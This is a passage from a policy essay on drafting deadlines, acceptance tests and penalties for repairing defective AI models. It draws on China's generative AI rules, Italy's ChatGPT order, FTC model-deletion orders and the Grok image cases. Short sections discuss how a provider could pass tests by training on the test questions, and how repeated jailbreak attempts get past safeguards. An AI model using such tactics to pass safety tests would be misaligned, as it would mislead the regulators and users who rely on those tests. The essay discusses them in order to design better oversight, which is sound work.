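The 46-day window for the dosage chatbot assumes that a filter is already running. An order therefore needs an early deadline for the filter, a later one for the repair, and a way to keep the provider working on the repair in between. Regulators in China and Italy both published texts with this structure on 11 April 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has written orders with fixed dates for destroying whole models. The gaps in all of these texts are as useful to someone drafting an order as the wording.

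### China's three months

China's internet regulator released draft national rules on generative AI for comment, titled *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). When a provider discovered forbidden content or a user reported it, Article 15 required the provider to filter the content and, within three months, prevent it from recurring "through such methods as optimization training", meaning further training of the existing model.

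Lawyers quickly objected. *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023) warned that a provider might be unable to trace where the content came from or retrain the model to stop producing it. *China's New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023) also found many Chinese lawyers unconvinced that the draft was enforceable. But Zhang read the three months as a grace period that would save the authorities from shutting down too many products.

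Three months was a fairly realistic period for what the draft called optimization training, which takes an estimated four to ten weeks. But the draft required that a kind of answer never recur, which no training method can guarantee. It also required generated content to be "true and accurate", so any factual mistake could have started a three-month period. The dosage chatbot's answers would have started 600 of these periods a day, all for the same defect. An order can avoid both problems by setting one date for the defect as a whole and stating how many dangerous answers may remain.

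The draft gave no date for the filter. Another article required providers to stop generating offending content once they knew about it, but set no deadline.

Seven Chinese agencies issued the final rules in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 14 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The final rules dropped the draft's three-month deadline and its duty to prevent every recurrence. They also replaced the duty to guarantee accuracy with a duty to take effective measures to improve it.

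The authorities could still order corrections "within a time limit", so the deadline was now set in each order instead of in the general rule. An official who has seen the defect can set a better date than a legislator who hasn't. But under the July text, a provider that receives no order has no deadline for the training. The rules are titled "interim", so anyone relying on them in 2026 should check whether later rules have changed them.

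### Nineteen days to bring back ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children out. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

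The two sides held a video meeting on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures as conditions for ChatGPT's return. The table groups them by what they changed.

| Measure | Date | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice, with a link that people see before they register | 30 April | The website |
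| Tools for users and others to object to training on their data | 30 April | The service, and perhaps the data for later models |
| Tool to have false personal data corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Possibly the model |
| New legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Legal documents |
| Age gate that relies on the age a user states | 30 April | The service |
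| Information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | Neither model nor service |
| Plan for real age checks | 31 May, with the rollout to begin by 30 September | The service |

The halt would end once OpenAI had met the conditions due on 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned the same day (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

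None of these conditions clearly required a change to the model's parameters. The correction tool came closest, but the authority did not say whether the provider had to correct or erase the data in the training set, in the parameters or only in the answers. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records OpenAI's replies. In April 2023 the company wrote that it was still researching how to correct false statements and people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. By November it said that it corrected errors where possible, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers. A year later the authority described the legal question of false output as far from resolved.

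The Italian order therefore worked well as an interim order, because ChatGPT returned within a month with better notices and a basic age gate. But the order set no final deadline for the model itself, and the hardest defect to fix remained after the service returned.

### What happened to the later dates

OpenAI met the conditions for ChatGPT's return before the deadline but did less well on the later measures. On 31 May it answered the demand for an age-check plan with a list of five possible methods, from credit cards to Italy's digital identity system. The authority replied that the company had to choose by September. On 29 September, one day before the rollout was due to begin, OpenAI announced it had chosen an outside firm, Yoti, to do the checks. After a short trial it changed some of the methods again.

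The campaign went worse. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, gave an interview to one of them and put up a web page, but it did not agree the content with the authority first or use radio and television, both of which the authority had required. OpenAI said it had been given little more than a month and had perhaps misread the order. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for the campaign.

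The later measures were harder, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI also had less reason to hurry after 28 April, when Italians could use ChatGPT again, because delay no longer kept it out of the Italian market.

The authority's original wording was also open to dispute, because it set no minimum length or audience for the campaign. In its 2024 decision, the authority ordered a second campaign and specified the requirements in far more detail. OpenAI had to submit a plan within 60 days, begin within 45 days of approval, run the campaign for six months and report on it within 60 days of its end.

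On 18 March 2026, the court in Rome annulled the whole decision, including the fine and the campaign requirement, because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's data protection authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Irish authority was in charge of cross-border EU cases from then on, and that the Italian authority should have handed over its unfinished case. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so it never decided whether the campaign had been good enough. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other decision of this kind had become final in Europe.

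The court overturned the fine, which came 19 months after the conditions, but not the orders of March and April 2023, which had achieved their purpose within weeks. It also noted that EU data protection law lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures in an emergency. One authority may therefore have the power to order the filter and another the power to order the repair. The first should send the file to the second immediately, because a late final deadline is of little use if it is unclear who can enforce it.

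### Ninety days to destroy a model

The FTC's orders concern models that companies built from data they should not have used. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and had developed face recognition models from its users' pictures. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete both the face data it had derived without consent and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the app's biometric data.

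Everalbum had to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. A sworn compliance report followed after a year, and the FTC told a privacy group that it would publish this report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected children's data through its Kurbo app without proper parental consent. A court approved the order against it on 3 March 2022. Millar and Marshall report that the company had to delete the data within 30 days. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the clause on models, which again allowed 90 days and required a sworn statement.

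The third company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, had used face recognition in its shops without taking reasonable steps against the risks. The FTC's February 2024 order gave it 45 days to delete the photos and videos, according to HIPAA Journal. The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the algorithms developed from those images and to direct third parties to delete theirs.

Deleting a file takes minutes, so most of the 90 days in the Everalbum order was presumably for finding every copy and building a replacement. The order did not expressly stop the company from using the old models in the meantime. That may be tolerable when the problem is how a company obtained its data, but not when the model is injuring people.

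A sworn statement works for an order to delete a file because an executive can know for certain that the file is gone. An order to repair a model should also require a test, because nobody can swear that a retrained chatbot will never again recommend a lethal dose.

All three orders were settlements from 2021 to 2024. They are good evidence of terms companies have accepted, but a weak guide to what the agency would demand in 2026. The Everalbum order still matters directly because it runs for 20 years.

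### The parts of a repair order

An order should describe the defect by what the model does. The official writing it may not yet know why the chatbot recommends bad doses, whereas the FTC could define the models it wanted deleted by the data that went into them. A clause could read: "The defect is any answer, in any language the service offers, that recommends an amount or combination of medicines likely to injure the person for whom the user is asking." This wording also covers the next version of the model. The order should also bind whoever takes over the business, as the Everalbum order did by naming the company's "successors and assigns".

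For the *interim measure*, the official should set a deadline and a required result and let the provider choose the method. The result should include two numerical limits, one on the dangerous answers that still get through and one on the sound answers that the filter blocks. The official should also specify a fallback that takes effect the same day if the filter fails, such as a block on all questions about medicines.

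Milestones should be ones that an outsider can check. OpenAI met a deadline for a plan by submitting a list of options, and a provider could do the same with a repair plan. A corrected version that a tester can query is much harder to fake. The milestones also have to keep some pressure on the provider after the emergency is over. A crude filter helps because it makes the product worse until the repair is done. If the official lets the provider remove the filter too early, the repair may go unfinished, as the Italian campaign did.

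The order should define the acceptance test from the start, including the pass mark, who will run the test, and the requirement that the filter be off during it. A running filter could hide the fact that the model hasn't been repaired. The pass mark should be stricter than the interim limit because users will use the repaired version indefinitely.

The reporting terms can copy those in the Everalbum order, which required sworn statements on fixed dates and further answers within ten days of a written request. That order also let FTC staff pose as consumers. An inspector with the same power could ask a chatbot about doses from an ordinary account, so that the provider could not arrange better answers for the inspection. Weekly figures should cover the dangerous answers caught and missed, the sound answers blocked and any reported injuries.

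The provider must also tell the companies that build on its model about the defect, extend the filter to them if it can, and give them a date on which the old version will stop working. Rite Aid's duty to direct third parties to delete their copies is a precedent, but how far such a direction binds third parties depends on their contracts.

The order should also state when the interim measure ends. Otherwise, a provider may decide that the filter is good enough and stop working on the model, and users will keep losing sound answers. Italy tied the end of its halt to OpenAI's compliance with the conditions, so the company could shorten the halt by working faster. A filter should likewise end when a specified event happens, and the official should have to review it by a set date if the event has not happened.

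A clause in the Everalbum order let the company keep material that a court or another authority required, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. An order about a dangerous model should go further and require the provider to preserve a copy of the defective version, out of public reach. Injured users may need it as evidence, and testers need it to compare with the repaired version.

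### A timetable for the dosage chatbot

In the sample below, day 0 is the day the provider receives the order. The filter may let through no more than 21 dangerous answers a day. The repaired version, with the filter off, may give no more than one dangerous answer in 20,000, or ten a day, and may refuse no more than 1 percent of the questions that the old version answered soundly.

| Day | Step | Reason for the date |
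|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider saves the defective version and its logs, and stops selling access to new business customers | Both take hours, and the number of people at risk stops growing |
| 1 | A filter covers the chatbot and all business customers; users see a warning, and business customers get written notice | xAI had a first block on Grok's hate speech within a day; the provider can warn users on screen |
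| 3 | An outside tester confirms that the filter meets its limit; if it doesn't, the provider blocks all questions about medicines | Dangerous answers from the logs give the tester material at once |
| 7 | The provider swears a report on whether earlier versions share the defect, which versions are in service and who will do which part of the repair | Comparing versions takes about a day, and the provider has its own customer records |
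| 14 | Outside pharmacists finish the test questions and keep them secret from the provider | The questions must be ready before the first corrected version |
| 21 | An improved filter blocks no more than 1 percent of sound answers | Anthropic had a new classifier in service in under three weeks |
| 30 | The tester examines a first corrected version, starting with children's doses and drugs such as insulin | Four weeks is the short end of the estimate for further training, and 16 days remain for corrections |
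| 46 | A corrected version passes the acceptance test and replaces the old one in the chatbot; the filter stays on | This is the best window in the earlier calculation |
| 60 | The last business customers change over, and the provider switches off the old version | They have known since day 1 and get two weeks to check their own products |
| 76 | The filter ends if the new version has stayed within its limit; otherwise the official reviews it | Thirty days of service give about six million real answers to check |

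Between days 46 and 76, the provider should also log what the new version would have answered without the filter. Otherwise the official would learn only how well the new version and the filter work together.

If the filter meets its limit from day 1, users will receive at most about 1,550 dangerous answers by day 46, compared with 27,600 without it. Of those 1,550, 600 come on the first day. Cutting an hour from that day prevents about 24 dangerous answers, slightly more than cutting a whole day from the rest of the window. An official with limited time to negotiate should therefore focus on the first 24 hours. If the provider can block every answer that contains a dose within six hours and refine the block later, the order should set a six-hour deadline for the block.

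Day 46 is the date most likely to be wrong, because it depends on invented costs and on the assumption that further training can fix the defect. The test on day 30 gives the official an early warning. If the corrected version is still far from the pass mark, the provider may have to retrain the model from scratch. The earlier calculation gave 136 days for a repair that produces nothing usable in its first 90, so retraining that starts on day 30 would be due on day 166. The official should grant the extra 120 days only with a stricter limit on the filter, because at 21 dangerous answers a day, the extension would add 2,520.

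## Testing the repair and dealing with missed deadlines

The sample order requires that on day 46 the repaired chatbot give no more than one dangerous answer in 20,000 with the filter off. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe dose in one conversation and a dangerous one in the next. A test can therefore show that dangerous answers are probably rarer than some limit, but no number of good answers can prove that the defect is gone.

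### How many clean answers are enough

If a share *p* of all answers is dangerous, the chance that *n* independent questions all get sound answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So if a tester asks *n* questions and sees no failure, the following holds with 95 percent confidence:

true failure rate < 3/n

Three thousand clean answers therefore support a failure rate below 0.1 percent. That sounds reassuring, but a service with ten million relevant requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day at that rate. An official should start from the number of failures a day that is tolerable and work backwards:

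questions needed = 3 × requests per day ÷ failures tolerated per day

The order for the dosage chatbot allows ten dangerous answers a day out of 200,000, so the tester needs to run 60,000 questions without a failure. For the service with ten million requests, the same limit would require three million questions.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good repair. Suppose the repaired model gives one dangerous answer in 40,000, half the permitted rate. In a test of 60,000 questions, it will probably still give at least one dangerous answer and fail. The tester can ask more questions and allow a few failures, which protects users equally well and is fairer to the provider.

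| Dangerous answers allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a model at half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 22 percent |
| 1 | 95,000 | 31 percent |
| 5 | 210,000 | 57 percent |
| 10 | 339,000 | 77 percent |

Even the longest of these tests has fewer questions than the chatbot normally gets in two days, so most of the effort goes into grading the answers. A program can compare each dose with a reference table and send doubtful answers to a pharmacist, but it will miss some dangerous ones. If it catches only 90 percent of them, the tester needs about 67,000 clean answers instead of 60,000.

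The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what people really ask. Sixty thousand questions made by varying 600 sentences mostly test 600 situations. The service's logs, with personal details removed, are a better source, and the pharmacists can add rare but serious cases such as insulin for a small child. Those cases should have their own pass mark, because a bad result on them might barely change the overall average.

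None of this accounts for someone who is trying to make the model fail. If one attempt in a thousand gets past the safeguards, a person who makes a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a jailbreak or an image generator, the tester should also report how many attempts a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards.

### Who keeps the questions

The provider's engineers need some examples of the defect to find its cause, but an outside tester should withhold the rest. If the provider trained the model on 500 examples and the tester then asked the same questions, a perfect score would show only that the model had learned those answers. The model might still recommend a dangerous dose when someone worded the question differently.

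Test questions are harder to keep secret with a hosted model, because they all arrive on the provider's own servers. The tester should use ordinary accounts, spread the questions over several days and write new ones for any later test.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model passes by luck. A model exactly at the permitted limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test. If the provider could submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40 percent. The order should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a longer test for each new attempt.

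### Checking what the repair broke

To find new faults, the tester can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers. The questions should include some about medicines that don't involve doses, such as questions about side effects and interactions, and a sample of everything else people use the chatbot for. Nobody can test for every fault a repair might cause, so these comparisons should continue after the new version is in service.

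The sample order also requires that the new version refuse no more than 1 percent of the questions that the old version answered soundly. If the tester asks 3,000 of those questions, the new version should refuse no more than 20. Thirty refusals would be exactly 1 percent of the sample, but the true rate could easily be above 1 percent.

### One defect, five authorities

Officials responding to Grok's sexualised images set deadlines without such a test. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could use Grok to edit any image posted there. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

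Five authorities responded in the next three months.

| Authority | What it demanded | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry, 2 January 2026 | A technical review of Grok, removal of unlawful content, and a report | Review immediately, removal "without delay", report within 72 hours; later extended to 7 January, 5 p.m. | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts, and prosecution |
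| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, 5 January | An explanation from X | 9 January | After an investigation, up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| California's attorney general, 16 January | An end to the images, and confirmation of the steps taken | Immediately; confirmation within five days | None stated |
| European Commission, 26 January | Nothing yet; it opened an investigation | No date | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act |
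| Amsterdam District Court, 26 March | An end to the images, and written confirmation of how | Immediately | €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each |

India's notice was the most detailed of the January demands. It required a review of how Grok processes prompts, handles images and applies its safeguards, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026). X used the extension and replied on 7 January. ThePrint reported that government sources called the reply "detailed, but not adequate". X had promised to act against users who made such images, but according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*, officials said it had not clearly explained which technical safeguards would prevent them. X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, government sources told Storyboard18. Both steps dealt with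 existing images and the people who had made them, not with the defect in the tool.

X answered Ofcom within the four-day deadline (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*), and three days later the regulator opened a formal investigation. California's cease and desist letter listed the laws that xAI appeared to be breaking (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), but such a letter is a warning, and the attorney general would have to sue to obtain a penalty. The European Commission's inquiry concerns X's duty to assess and reduce Grok's risks before adding it to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

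The three precise dates in January were all deadlines for a reply. None was a deadline for Grok to pass a test, and none came with a description of the test.

### Restrictions, and what testers found

xAI tightened Grok several times that month. By its own account it strengthened the filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and by 20 January the companies said that similar limits applied worldwide.

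The restriction to paying users reduced the number of people who could make the images and made those people easier to trace, but subscribers could still make the same images. The later measures were closer to a repair, but two outside tests found gaps in them. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the result on X without any sign of moderation. On 6 March, lawyers for xAI and X "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing.

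Offlimits had already sued, and the ruling, Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), deals closely with how a company can prove a repair. The companies' lawyers had asked Offlimits for the exact prompts, account details and results so that the companies could investigate. The request was reasonable, because engineers need examples. After Offlimits sent some, the companies re-entered its prompts, reported that Grok now refused them, and offered this as evidence of a repair. The judge found it insufficient. The refusals could have come from a real repair, a block on those particular words, or luck.

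The judge also noticed contradictions. The companies said Grok could not produce child abuse images, yet argued that nobody could guarantee 100 percent compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal. The measures they described covered grok.com and X, but apparently not the separate Grok app.

One video is enough to disprove a claim of impossibility, but it cannot show how often Grok failed, so the court could not tell how much the January restrictions had helped. It did not need to know, because once Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt, the companies had to show that their measures worked, and they had no measurements to offer.

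The order applies to undressed images of people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where a person in a photograph lives, xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere. This goes further than the order's wording but may well be right in practice. The American order against Claude Fable 5 had the same effect when Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

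### No final decision after eleven months

According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March using its own accounts and devices. No results appear to be public. Ofcom had concluded that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that under certain conditions, accounts without an age check could still reach pornography on X. X corrected this immediately when Ofcom raised it, a change the audit may have contributed to. In October, Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. The part about illegal images is still open.

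*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either. In January, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X kept adjusting its filters. Each partial correction thus made an urgent order less likely, although nobody had published measurements of how well the corrections worked.

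Meanwhile, the complaints continued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated images on the platform in June. Hosting old images is a different fault from producing new ones, so this is weaker evidence about the repair than the Dutch test is. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026). In September, xAI failed to get Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes suspended while it challenges the law, so the ban remains in force (Nieuws.nl, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*, 2026).

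### Contempt of court

In the United States, a party that disobeys an injunction can be held in *contempt*. In civil contempt, the judge uses fines, or in extreme cases prison, to make the party comply or to compensate the other side. The claimant has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the reasonable doubt that was enough in Amsterdam. The Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a judge should not find civil contempt if there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the conduct, so vague orders favour the defendant. If the order contains the acceptance test, the claimant only has to show that the model failed it.

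The form of the fine also affects how easily it can be enforced. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union $64 million for hundreds of violations of a detailed injunction during a strike. The Supreme Court treated the $52 million still in dispute as criminal punishment, which requires a jury trial. A daily fine for failing to do one specific thing is normally civil, because the defendant can end it by complying. So a fine of $95,000 for each day after day 46 until a version passes is easier to enforce than a fine for each dangerous answer.

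A defendant can argue *impossibility*, but it must produce evidence that it cannot comply now, and many courts reject the defence if the defendant caused the difficulty. If the order accepts withdrawal as compliance, the provider of a hosted model will rarely succeed with this defence, because it can switch off its own service. The defence is genuine for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, which the provider cannot switch off.

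The defence of *substantial compliance* is more promising. Some federal appeal courts, including the one that covers California, excuse a few technical violations by a party that has taken all reasonable steps to obey. Suppose the dosage chatbot gives 11 dangerous answers on one day instead of ten, after weeks within its limit. A judge who accepts this defence would probably excuse that, but should be less lenient with a provider that never measured the rate.

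### TiVo's two instructions

Providers accused of contempt will often say that they have replaced the defective version. The leading American case on this argument is *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), about digital video recorders.

A Texas jury found in 2006 that EchoStar's recorders infringed TiVo's patent. The judge issued an injunction ordering EchoStar to stop making and selling the infringing recorders and, within 30 days, to disable the recording function in most of those already in customers' homes. Instead of disabling it, EchoStar had 15 engineers spend about 8,000 hours writing new software, which it sent to the recorders. EchoStar had a lawyer's opinion that the new version did not infringe, but the trial judge found the company in contempt of both parts of the injunction.

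On appeal, the full Federal Circuit set out a new test for redesigned products. The court first compares the new product with the old one, looking only at the features the claimant used to prove infringement. If a significant change to those features makes the products more than "colorably different", contempt is the wrong procedure and the claimant has to bring a new case. If the difference is only superficial, the court asks whether the new product still infringes. The claimant must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, both that the products are not more than colorably different and that the new one infringes.

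The Federal Circuit sent the first instruction back to the trial judge for this comparison, but it upheld the contempt finding on the second because EchoStar had never disabled the recorders. EchoStar argued that the second instruction could not sensibly apply to recorders that no longer infringed. The court replied that EchoStar should have raised this in its first appeal. It also rejected EchoStar's engineers' hours and lawyer's opinion as defences to contempt, although a judge may consider good faith when setting the penalty. The companies settled soon afterwards for $500 million. This was almost five years after the original order, though an appeal had suspended the order for part of that time.

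Comparing features would be very difficult with a language model. Retraining changes billions of parameters, so a provider could always say that the new version is different, even if it gave exactly the same dangerous doses. An order that defines the defect by the model's answers avoids most of this dispute. It should also contain a plain instruction, like TiVo's second one, that a judge can check without comparing any software. For instance, it could require the chatbot to stop answering questions about medicines on day 47 unless a version has passed the test.

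### Daily penalties in Europe

Dutch courts attach the penalty to the original order, so the claimant does not have to prove contempt in a second case before the money is due. The company can still dispute in court that it broke the order. The money goes to the claimant, which gives a foundation like Offlimits a reason to keep testing. German fines for disobeying an injunction go to the state, and a court imposes them only after finding that the company violated the injunction and was at fault.

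One weakness of the Amsterdam penalty is that it reaches its maximum after 100 days. If xAI had violated the order every day from 26 March, the penalty would have stopped growing in early July, with €30 million due from the three companies together. In an older Dutch dispute over ski jackets, described by IE-Forum (2026), a judge gave the supermarket chain Lidl six hours to stop selling and advertising the jackets, with a penalty of €20,000 a day up to €200,000. That maximum is reached after ten days, which may be enough time to remove a product from some stores. For an AI model, the cap should be high enough that the penalty keeps growing for longer than the longest plausible repair, which for full retraining is about seven months.

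The penalty is also the same whether Grok produces one forbidden image in a day or a hundred thousand. The companies had told the court that they could not guarantee perfection, so a provider in their position might pay the full penalty even after an excellent repair, and would then have little reason to attempt one. A judge cannot announce a permitted number of child abuse images, but can keep the ban absolute and set the daily penalty according to the failure rate that an outside tester measures.

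No payment under the Amsterdam order appears to have been publicly reported. The judge said the companies would owe nothing if they really had made the images impossible, as they claimed.

### When to grant more time

American courts can change an injunction if the party seeking the change shows that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the new terms must be suitably tailored to what changed. The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case in which Boston officials had agreed to build a jail with single cells before the number of prisoners grew beyond the forecasts. New facts can justify a change if they make compliance much more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the order unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public interest. A party cannot normally rely on something it expected when it agreed to the order.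 Dutch law is narrower and lets the judge suspend, reduce or lift a daily penalty if compliance proves impossible.

Under the *Rufo* standard, "retraining takes months" is a poor reason for an extension, because everyone knew that on day 0. A finding on day 30 that only retraining from scratch can remove the bad doses would be a better reason.

An extension is justified if the filter has stayed within its limit throughout, the provider asks before the deadline, and the tests show the model has improved. As in recall law, the official should also ask whether more people could do the work faster. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. A company with a team of that size should hire more people before it asks for an extension.

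The provider should give something in return for an extension. It could accept a stricter limit on the filter, pay the daily charge and let the tester examine each new version as it appears. With a limit of ten dangerous answers a day instead of 21, a 120-day extension would add at most 1,200 dangerous answers.

The provider should usually also put the unfinished repair into service. Suppose the version of day 46 gives 40 dangerous answers a day with the filter off. It fails the test, which permits ten, but the old version gives 600. If the filter catches the same share of errors as before, only one or two a day will reach users. The filter may miss more of the remaining errors, so the tester has to check. Even so, replacing the old version and extending the deadline would probably protect people better than holding the new one back until it passes the test.

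### When to stop extending

The model should be withdrawn after a missed deadline if the interim measure has failed and no narrower measure works, or if the provider refuses testing or falsifies its reports. It should also be withdrawn if the failure rate has barely fallen between two tests and the users' alternatives are safer. A provider that needs a second extension should show a new cause for the delay.

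xAI could have made a narrow withdrawal from the first day by switching off Grok's editing of photographs of people and leaving the chatbot running. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Both lifted their blocks within weeks. Ofcom would need a court order to have internet providers block X, and can ask for one only in the most serious cases.

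The Amsterdam order instead bars X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as Grok breaks the ban on undressing people. The withdrawal therefore begins and ends with the violation, and nobody has to apply for a new order. But the order lacks an agreed way to tell when the violation has ended. In the dosage order, the acceptance test would serve this purpose. If the chatbot stopped answering questions about medicines on day 47, it could start again on the day a corrected version passed the test on questions the provider had not seen before.
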